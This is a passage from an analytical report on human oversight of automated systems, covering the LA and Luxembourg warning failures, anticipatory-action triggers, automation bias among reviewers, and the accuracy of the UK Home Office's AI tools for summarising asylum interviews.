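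Seven years later, on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near a new wildfire, the Kenneth Fire. The warning went to about 10 million people, nearly everyone in the county. A report by the congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had marked the correct area. The software supplier's system then probably lost the area because of a network disruption, and the system did not warn staff that it was missing. A correction followed about 20 minutes later. Garcia's account puts the fault more on the last check than on the operator, who could not see what the phones would receive.

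Both cases suggest the same precautions. The final screen should show a map and the number of phones the alert will reach, both taken from the outgoing message, because an operator who expects to reach a few thousand people will stop on seeing 10 million. Test alerts should have a separate screen. The agency should write its correction in advance and authorize whoever can send an alert to send the correction through the same channel. It should also hold timed rehearsals of the cancellation. In the campsite example, issuing first is an acceptable default only if the officer who finds the faulty gauge can reach the campers within a minute or two.

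A second approver is worth having if the delay fits into the time left. With 5 minutes to spare, a colleague can take 30 seconds to check the warning, but if the colleague is absent, the warning must go out without waiting.

### Hours: deciding each case by a deadline

When a flood or eruption is hours away, a person has time to weigh each case but needs a deadline for deciding. If a river town expects water at 04:00, and it takes half an hour to reach everyone and three hours to empty the lower streets, the officer must decide by 00:30. Until then she can check the gauge, ring the next town upstream and wait for a newer forecast. At 00:30 the warning goes out if the latest forecast is still above the threshold and she hasn't cancelled it.

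Luxembourg had several days in July 2021 and still warned too late. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Signals without action*, reconstructed the flood from official documents, forecasts and broadcasts:

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Some forecast scenarios begin to show extreme rain |
| 11 July | An index of how unusual the forecast rain is reaches 0.8, a very strong signal |
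| 13 July, 07:00 | The weather service issues a yellow rain warning for the next day |
| 14 July, early hours | Flooding begins |
| 14 July, 07:00 | Orange rain warning, valid from 12:00 |
| 14 July, 17:20 | Red flood alert |
| Midnight, going into 15 July | The national Crisis Unit meets for the first time |

The flood damaged more than 6,500 homes and cost over €145 million. The forecasters had good data, but the rules gave them no way to act on probabilities. The flood plan allowed a red alert only once the river had reached the alert level, so no forecast could trigger one. Rain warnings depended on expected totals at a single station, Findel, which recorded 74.2 mm in 12 hours, its wettest day since observations began in 1947. The rain warning never went to red, which required 80 mm in 24 hours or 45 mm in six. A station 12 km away measured 105.8 mm in a day, but its readings didn't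 count, nor did those from more than 35 stations that belonged to the agricultural service.

After the red alert, each step waited for the previous one. Officials had to assess the situation, and then the prime minister had to decide whether to convene the Crisis Unit. A scheduled message on the government's alert app never went out because a security certificate had expired. On the evening of 13 July, a television presenter told viewers that foreign services were talking about 100 litres per square metre but that Luxembourg's warning level was only yellow.

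"The system was designed to wait for certainty as a trigger for action," Da Costa says in the University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* (2026). His co-author Jess Neumann adds that better forecasting technology alone won't remove the risk. Even a perfect AI rain forecast would have been subject to the same rules, which the researchers say remain largely unchanged. Luxembourg has since introduced a system that can send alerts to every phone in an area, but someone still has to decide to use it.

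Da Costa and colleagues recommend giving forecast probabilities a formal role in the warning rules, and counting the other stations. This seems right, although a study of one flood can't show how many false alarms such a rule would raise. An authority could find out by counting how often in the past twenty years the index reached 0.8 without a flood following. An early red alert doesn't guarantee safety either. Neighbouring countries issued theirs on 13 July, yet more than 180 people died in Germany, where over a third of the residents in one survey said they had received no alert.

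Some Luxembourg municipalities don't rely entirely on the national warning chain. In *Warning cultures in practice*, Da Costa, Cloke and colleagues describe "shadow systems", local arrangements that fill its gaps. These can save lives, but they depend on who happens to work in the town hall.

### Days to months: agreeing the trigger in advance

Anticipatory action reduces the waiting by settling the funding decisions in advance. Before the season starts, the agency, the donor and the government agree what forecast probability will trigger funding, how much money will be released, what it will pay for, and who will deliver the aid. They decide months ahead whether 60%, for example, is certain enough, using a cost-loss rule if they have one. The money is then released when the forecast reaches the agreed probability.

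Many schemes use two triggers. In Bangladesh in July 2020, a flood forecast about ten days ahead put UN agencies on standby, and a second about five days ahead released the funds. The World Food Programme sent cash to about 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found these households 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got no cash. The natural time for human review is between the two triggers, since the agency can stand its staff down cheaply if the second forecast is weaker.

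If a trigger is wrong, the error takes effect just as automatically. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. Payment depended on a model's estimate of how many people the drought would affect. The model used measured rainfall rather than a forecast, but the policy relied on an automatic trigger in the same way. The rains failed, and the government found that about 6.5 million people needed food. The model's estimate was about 21,000, too low for a payment. ActionAid's *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017) attributes the error to the model's assumption that farmers had planted a type of maize that takes four months or more to ripen. Most had planted one that ripens in about three months and needs rain at different times. After a survey of farmers, the insurer recalculated and agreed to pay $8.1 million. The money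 arrived in January 2017, nine months after the president had declared a disaster.

Nobody in Malawi doubted that there was a drought, but people had no quick way to overrule the trigger when it failed to release the money. A veto can only stop false alarms, so a scheme should also let people release the money without the trigger, for example if two of three named officials report crop failure in an agreed number of districts. The insurer or donor should have to respond within a week or two. Asking farmers before the season what they were sowing would have cost even less.

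Forecasts of displacement and hunger rarely justify an automatic payment of this size, because they reach further ahead and the right response varies. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model estimates how many people in a country will be displaced by conflict and other pressures one to three years ahead. Such models learn from gradual changes in violence, economies and past displacement, and they tend to predict poorly when a new war begins. An organisation can use them when deciding where to hire staff or when asking donors for money, and it has weeks to consult people who know the country. It should also consider who else will see the numbers, since a neighbouring government could use a forecast of arrivals to close its border.

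When people have plenty of time to review a warning, they can end up postponing the decision. Analysts warned of a food crisis in Somalia from August 2010. The United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and the response grew quickly only after that. A study for the UN's food agency and the US-funded famine warning network later estimated that about 258,000 people died. With a fixed deadline, donors could have considered each warning carefully and still acted by the spring. An agency that receives a forecast in November could set 15 January as the decision date, name a decision-maker, and agree that if she hasn't decided by then, the first tenth of the money goes out while the discussion continues.

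## Making human review catch errors

Even when a deadline gives a reviewer time to examine an output, she may still approve it when it is wrong. Suppose software produces 1,000 interview summaries, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 70 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 70%, but also introduce errors into 18 (2%) of the 900 correct summaries. After review, 30 of the original errors and 18 new ones remain, a residual error of 48 summaries. Review has roughly halved the number of errors, but the reviewers introduced more than a third of those that remain.

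The share of outputs that are wrong after review is *e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the share wrong before review, *k* is the catch rate and *w* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. The table applies this formula to 1,000 outputs, with *w* fixed at 2%.

| Tool and reviewers | Wrong before review | Caught | Added by review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
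| 10% wrong, 70% catch rate | 100 | 70 | 18 | 48 |
| 10% wrong, 33% catch rate | 100 | 33 | 18 | 85 |
| 2% wrong, 70% catch rate | 20 | 14 | 20 | 26 |

In the last row, the tool is much better but the reviewers are the same, and review increases the number of errors. With these reviewers, that happens whenever fewer than about 2.8% of the tool's outputs are wrong. Review could still be worth having if the errors it removes do more harm than the ones it adds. If each of the tool's errors is a missed threat to someone's life, and does ten times as much harm as an error the reviewers add, review cuts the total harm in the last row from 200 units to 80.

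### Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as when an officer evacuates a town because of a faulty gauge. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as when an officer never looks at the river because no alarm has sounded.

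Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

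Reviewers also check less when checking is hard work. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A caseworker who can approve a summary with one click but has to fill in a form to change it may likewise leave errors uncorrected.

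Reviewers can't find some errors without the source material. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a reader can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in a document shows what is missing from it. The only way to find an omission is to do the work again. The caseworker who refused the woman's claim could not have learned about the militia commander from the summary, however carefully they read it.

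Fear of blame gives reviewers another reason to agree with the system. A caseworker who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone, while one who wrongly agrees can say she followed the tool. The incentive to agree is stronger where only overrides need a manager's permission.

### Can people oversee an algorithm at all?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask, so the policies make faulty tools look safe and let suppliers and agencies push responsibility onto front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

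The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool marked the most serious cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that the system had been calculating some scores from wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced, using records of 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

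The workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers seem to have recognised real danger.

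A family with a mistaken label might still have needed an investigation for another reason, so these percentages aren't catch rates. The gap of 9 percentage points for the mistaken labels is also modest, but the workers clearly didn't follow the score blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It's unclear whether staff hired later would do as well. If an asylum authority trains new caseworkers on summaries alone, they may never develop the skill the authority relies on to catch the software's mistakes.

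Green and De-Arteaga can both be right, since neither claims that all reviewers behave alike. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out when people and AI work well together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

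People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

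Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a gain similar to the earlier one. They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 results allowed that comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so individual figures may contain errors, though the broad pattern matches the earlier analysis.

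*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of diagnosis by 50 physicians, shows the same loss. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% and those without one 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

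The experiments give an agency a reason to measure how well its staff and its tool each perform alone before assuming that the two together will be safer. They don't show that an asylum authority should remove its caseworkers. They mostly measure average performance, in which a fatal mistake counts the same as any other, and they rarely involve decisions that someone must answer for.

### Reviewing the output of language models

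Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so reviewers can't rely on clumsy wording to reveal errors. Most of the recent studies come from medicine, which resembles asylum work in that a trained person reads AI output about an individual and a mistake can do serious harm. None of the studies tested asylum officers or flood forecasters.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary-care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. The second row of the table uses their 33% catch rate, with reviewers missing 67 of the 100 errors and adding 18 of their own.

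Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors. Since only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

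The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI support made a right decision about ten times as likely, but incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the participants' baseline.

People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated AI's influence more highly than students whose accuracy hadn't changed did. An authority that asks caseworkers how confident they are in a tool will therefore learn little about how many errors they catch.

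Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The models may also all make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the reviewer trust a wrong output more.

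### Where the findings conflict

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers did far better than Biro's physicians, most likely because a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's mistakes usually read well. If so, an agency shouldn't treat success in checking transcripts as evidence that its staff can check summaries.

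Researchers also disagree about whether omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements. *For the record* says they may be, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. Those physicians could compare each draft with the patient's message, which may have helped them notice omissions. The study also had only four faulty drafts, too few to show which kind of error is harder to spot.

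Reviewers can disagree even about what counts as an omission. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately judged 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both did for only 71. An agency's measured catch rate will therefore depend on who decides what the summary should have contained. Still, in 24 of the 25 summaries, the software found at least one omission that both clinicians accepted. A list of possible omissions would give an asylum reviewer specific points to check in the transcript.

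The evidence on whether explanations of the AI's answers help is the least consistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because they made the answer easy to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of a misleading answer.

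Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and explanations persuade reviewers to accept 5 more of its correct answers and 3 more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch falls by 30 points. This is an improvement in average performance, but an authority that relies on review to prevent refoulement should not treat it as one. An explanation is most useful when it leads the reviewer to the evidence, for example by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage in the transcript.

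### A procedure for review

The following procedure is meant for decisions about individuals, where there are hours or days to spare:

1. The reviewer reads the source material before she sees the AI output.
2. She records the decisive facts and her provisional view.
3. She opens the output and compares it with her notes. The agency sets a minimum time for the whole case.
4. She gives a reason whether she agrees or overrides, and cites the passage that supports it.
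5. The agency regularly slips in outputs with planted errors and counts how many she catches.

| Step | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source first | Hotline workers who kept access to the records often corrected for wrong scores. Without the source, nobody can find an omission | No trial has isolated the effect of access |
| Record a view first | Experiments show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance | Whether this holds in long interviews and over months of routine work |
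| Minimum time | People check less under mental strain | Only plausible. No study cited here tested a minimum |
| Reasons for agreeing too | People correct less when correcting takes extra effort, so equal effort should help | Only plausible. Staff may paste in stock phrases |
| Planted errors | They measure the catch rate directly, as in the medical trials | Whether regular tests also raise it |

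The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each short written case and still did worse when the advice was wrong, so time alone isn't enough. A minimum review time mainly prevents managers from setting targets that make steps 1 and 2 impossible. It should apply to the weekly average as well as to each case, or staff will leave files open while they do something else.

Agencies should plant errors in closed cases, so that no applicant's safety depends on whether the reviewer notices them. The errors should include missing, altered and invented facts. The medical trials planted errors in up to half of their cases, but an agency should use far fewer, because reviewers who expect an error in every second file will be more alert than they are in ordinary work. A second person should also check the reviewers' overrides, because planted errors don't show how often reviewers replace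 a correct output with a wrong one.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If a team catches 140 of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%. The agency can therefore use the results to judge the procedure long before it can fairly judge individual staff.

A duty officer with two minutes to veto a flash-flood warning doesn't have time to follow these steps. She can practise beforehand on recordings of past nights, some with a faulty gauge and some with a real flood that the model rated as unlikely. The agency would then know roughly how often she makes the right decision in two minutes, and whether the veto is worth having.

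### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an asylum authority holds 5,000 interviews a year, each lasting about three hours. The times below are assumptions, and a real authority should replace them with its own measurements.

| Task | Minutes per case | Cases | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | 60 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Record the decisive facts and a provisional view | 10 | 5,000 | 833 |
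| Compare with the AI summary | 10 | 5,000 | 833 |
| Write the reasons | 10 | 5,000 | 833 |
| Review cases with planted errors | 90 | 200 | 300 |
| Second person checks overrides | 90 | 440 | 660 |
| **Total** | | | **About 8,460** |

The figure of 440 overrides comes from the first example, where reviewers changed 88 of every 1,000 summaries. If each person has 1,000 hours a year for careful review after leave, training and other duties, the authority needs nine people.

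Without the software, caseworkers would still read the transcript and record the decisive facts, which would take 5,833 hours, the work of six people. The tool and its safeguards therefore add about 2,630 hours of work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

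The extra hours may still be worthwhile. If caseworkers notice 95 of 100 decisive facts in a transcript, and the summary alerts them to half of those they missed, the authority recovers 125 facts a year, at about 21 extra hours each. That is a reasonable use of staff time when a missed threat could send someone back to be killed. But if the authority budgets for the tool to save time, staff will be under pressure to skip the transcript. Checking the summary alone would take six minutes and need only half a post, but it would catch almost no omissions.

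### What humanitarian guidance asks for

Aid organisations usually call this kind of oversight "human in the loop". The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May 2026 guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, says they should decide in advance where review must happen and choose reviewers with the right knowledge and authority. It also says that overriding the AI should be easy, that staff should record every override, and that a named person should answer for each decision. It warns about automation bias and recommends training staff to question outputs. The Academy's companion guide, *Ethical AI use and decision-making in humanitarian work*, adds that staff should check AI outputs against field data and community reports, in person where possible, and record how they resolved any discrepancies.

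This advice is sensible, especially the point about checking other sources, which addresses the hardest part of the problem by helping reviewers find what the output left out. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes what reviewers' knowledge can achieve, using examples from GANNET, a system run by Data Friendly Space, which helped to produce the guides. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, GANNET treated government propaganda as crisis information, and reviewers who knew the country identified it. In another case, GANNET cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon. It also combined Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza.

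Mahanta and Johnson warn that reviewers who don't understand a system can become "passive validators", and they recommend deeper review for outputs that affect how aid is distributed. But they describe only errors that people found and don't count the ones analysts missed, so readers can't use their account to calculate what share of errors human review catches.

The guides also set no minimum review time, don't ask reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's output, and include no test with planted errors. The first guide claims that checking always takes less time than a flawed finding would waste, which is untrue when a campsite has only five minutes to act.

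Recording only overrides can mislead an agency about how often its tool is wrong. If the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 33% of them, an agency that counts only the corrections would estimate an error rate of 3.3% instead of 10%. If reviewers stopped checking, there would be no overrides to record and the tool would appear perfect.

An agency can work out what share of the tool's errors its reviewers must catch by first deciding how much error it will accept after review. If 10% of outputs are wrong, reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct ones, and the agency accepts errors in at most 4% of cases after review, reviewers must catch at least 78% of the tool's errors. A team that catches 140 of 200 planted errors, or 70%, would fall short, and the agency would have to improve the tool or the review before relying on either.

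## Using AI in asylum claims and age assessments

How much error an asylum authority can accept after review depends on whether the errors are wrongful refusals or wrongful grants. Refusing a person who needs protection can lead to her death. Granting protection to someone who doesn't need it costs public money and is unfair to others, but the state can reopen the case later, for example if it discovers that the person lied.

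### Why a wrong refusal weighs more

The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids refoulement, which means returning refugees to a place where they face a threat to life or freedom because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The Convention has narrow exceptions for people who endanger the country sheltering them. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids returning anyone to a place where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, and it allows no exceptions.

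Applicants can qualify for asylum even if persecution is less likely than not. British courts ask whether there is a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of it, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court accepted that a one-in-ten chance can be enough. Courts usually avoid putting a number on the standard, but if it is about 10%, the cost-loss rule implies that returning someone who is then persecuted counts as 9 times as bad as protecting someone who would have been safe. If the standard were 50%, the two errors would count equally.

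Under this standard, a person who faces a 10% risk of harm at home is a refugee even if nothing would have happened to her there. So even if similar people went back and came to no harm, that does not show that a grant of asylum was wrong.

Britain has made part of the test stricter. For claims made since 28 June 2022, the caseworker first decides whether the applicant more likely than not has the characteristic she claims, such as a political opinion, and really fears persecution because of it. The lower standard now applies only to the danger she would face on return.

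When the standard of proof is low, one sentence in a summary can decide a claim. Suppose a caseworker would put the woman's risk of harm at 20% if they knew about the militia commander's visits, and at 3% if they didn't. A summary that omits the visits would turn a grant into a refusal. If the two estimates were 80% and 60%, the same omission wouldn't change the decision. The error rate of summaries therefore doesn't measure how many decisions the errors change.

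Refugees often can't prove what happened to them. Under UNHCR's handbook on refugee status, decision-makers should give applicants the benefit of the doubt once they have checked the available evidence and find the applicant generally credible, with a coherent and plausible account. An error that creates a false contradiction can therefore do as much damage as an omission. BusinessLIVE's *Lost in translation* (2023) describes translation apps that turned names into months, mixed up pronouns and gave wrong time frames in US asylum cases. If "he" becomes "she" in one document, the applicant may seem to have changed her story in the next. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he worked on, though this is one person's estimate about older tools.

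### What the two British tools do

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The notes condense other reports, so a detail can be lost in either round of shortening. If a search answer leaves out an exception for relatives of deserters, every caseworker who asks the same question may get the same mistake.

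The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
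| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time staff spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that reviews fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy search, staff saved about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's finding that decision quality didn't change is therefore based only on summaries that experts had already filtered.

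That finding is also weak because reviewers checked only a sample of the decisions, and the Home Office doesn't give the sample's size. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases, and about 60% had met the standard, chance alone could have produced a difference of 11 percentage points between the two groups, so the pilot couldn't rule out a fall of that size in the share of decisions meeting the standard. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test for differences among all groups of applicants.

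The often-repeated figure that 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries comes from six of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first phase. With so few replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 44%, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Another 42% said the summary gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports this as the share who got the "correct information", which is a different and more alarming claim.

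Caseworkers also complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said this was why they saved little time.

In interviews, staff said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences them, as the trials with medical students showed. The Home Office warned that the pilot units weren't representative and that its methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended fixing the limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

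### Checks after the rollout

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that AI policy search was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and that AI interview summaries followed in April 2026. The digital rights campaign group based the report on a six-month investigation with two members of Parliament.

Home Office specialists checked 203 live AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22% (95% interval roughly 17% to 28%, if the sample was random). The remaining 19 have no published explanation. If they all failed too, the rate would be 32%.

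Summaries that failed or were flagged went to another review, where 30 of 56 failed. If this review replaced the original verdicts, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%, with an interval of about 10% to 20%. Open Rights Group gives both rates and calls them significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists used different criteria, which makes the comparison less certain.

The Home Office said in a September freedom-of-information reply, which Illingworth quotes, that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone can't fail it.

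This is a serious flaw in the test, because the summary that omitted the militia commander's visits could have passed if the rest was accurate and useful for orientation. The pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, and the live failure rate might have been higher under that rule. But the published accounts don't explain how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. If they picked difficult cases or ones that caseworkers had complained about, the rate for all summaries would be lower.

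Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated. The percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, and Illingworth traces that estimate to an average of 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. Eastern Eye's *Whistleblower says asylum system riddled with fraud, 'almost no aspect' works properly* cites official figures of 115,394 initial decisions in the year to June 2026, an average of about 38,500 every four months. If each decision had one summary, specialists checked about 0.5%.

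A random sample of 203 gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 10,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small percentage checked isn't a good reason to distrust the failure rate. But checking so few summaries means hardly any faulty ones get corrected. At a failure rate of 15% to 22%, about 5,800 to 8,500 of 38,500 summaries would be faulty. The 203 checks, spread over dozens of nationalities, are also too few to show whether the tool does worse for any one of them.

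Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Because reporting is voluntary, the low number doesn't show that errors were rare or harmless.

Even less is known about the policy search tool. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, which republishes parliamentary answers. By August, EIN reports, another minister confirmed that testing had stopped. The pilot figures cover only users' opinions of the answers. Users found that 82% of queries produced enough information and references, while 5% of those surveyed, about two people, lacked confidence in the tool's accuracy.

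### What the age of the model implies

Open Rights Group says both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Illingworth points out that no published government document names the model, so this has not been officially confirmed.

Even if the failure rate is right, it is weak evidence of how often a newer model would fail on the same transcripts. Newer models may well make fewer factual mistakes, but the rate also depends on the transcripts and on the Home Office's unpublished instructions. No model can recover an answer that the interpreter mistranslated or that the interviewer never asked for. The missing references were a design choice, and a newer model wouldn't add them unless instructed to.

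Omissions may also decline more slowly than factual errors. Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. That was an informal test in another field, so it is only a reason to check whether the same is true in asylum work.

The Home Office could run the 203 transcripts through a newer model and have the same specialists mark the old and new summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. The specialists should be able to fail a summary for omitting a decisive fact. Until someone does this, neither the 22% nor a newer model's general reputation is good evidence of how well an upgraded tool would perform.

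### How well caseworkers decide without AI

*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the best available baseline for asylum casework without AI. The inspection covered June to December 2025, before the summarisation tool's full rollout. The policy search tool was already in use for part of that time, so the baseline isn't purely human.

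The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to reach one of its top two quality scores. Inspectors calculated that 54% did so in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. A lower score means the work contained significant or serious errors, but not always that the outcome was wrong.

The finding that got the most press attention is based on only 47 decisions to grant asylum. A Home Office casework team, not the inspectors, sampled them from a set of 348 in August and September 2025. In 37 of the 47 (79%), the team found too little evidence to make a decision and concluded that they were likely to be incorrect. Tuckett calls this "only one limited exercise". Zur Zeit, an Austrian magazine, applied the result to all of the roughly 34,500 grants in 2025. Even if the 47 were a random sample, the result would apply only to the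 348, and the true share among them would be about 64% to 89%.

People granted asylum without enough evidence may still have needed protection, and a better interview might have supplied the missing evidence. The sample also contained no refusals, so it can't show how often Britain refuses people who should have received protection, the error that leads to refoulement.

The inspectors also read 102 case files, 48 of them refusals, which is more useful evidence on this point, although it produced no error rate. They found interviewers who didn't explore important facts, told applicants to keep their answers short, and recorded relevant facts badly. More than 80% of the decision-makers who answered a survey said they had too little time for interviews. The Home Office replied that a more flexible interview model, introduced in November 2024, allows up to three hours.

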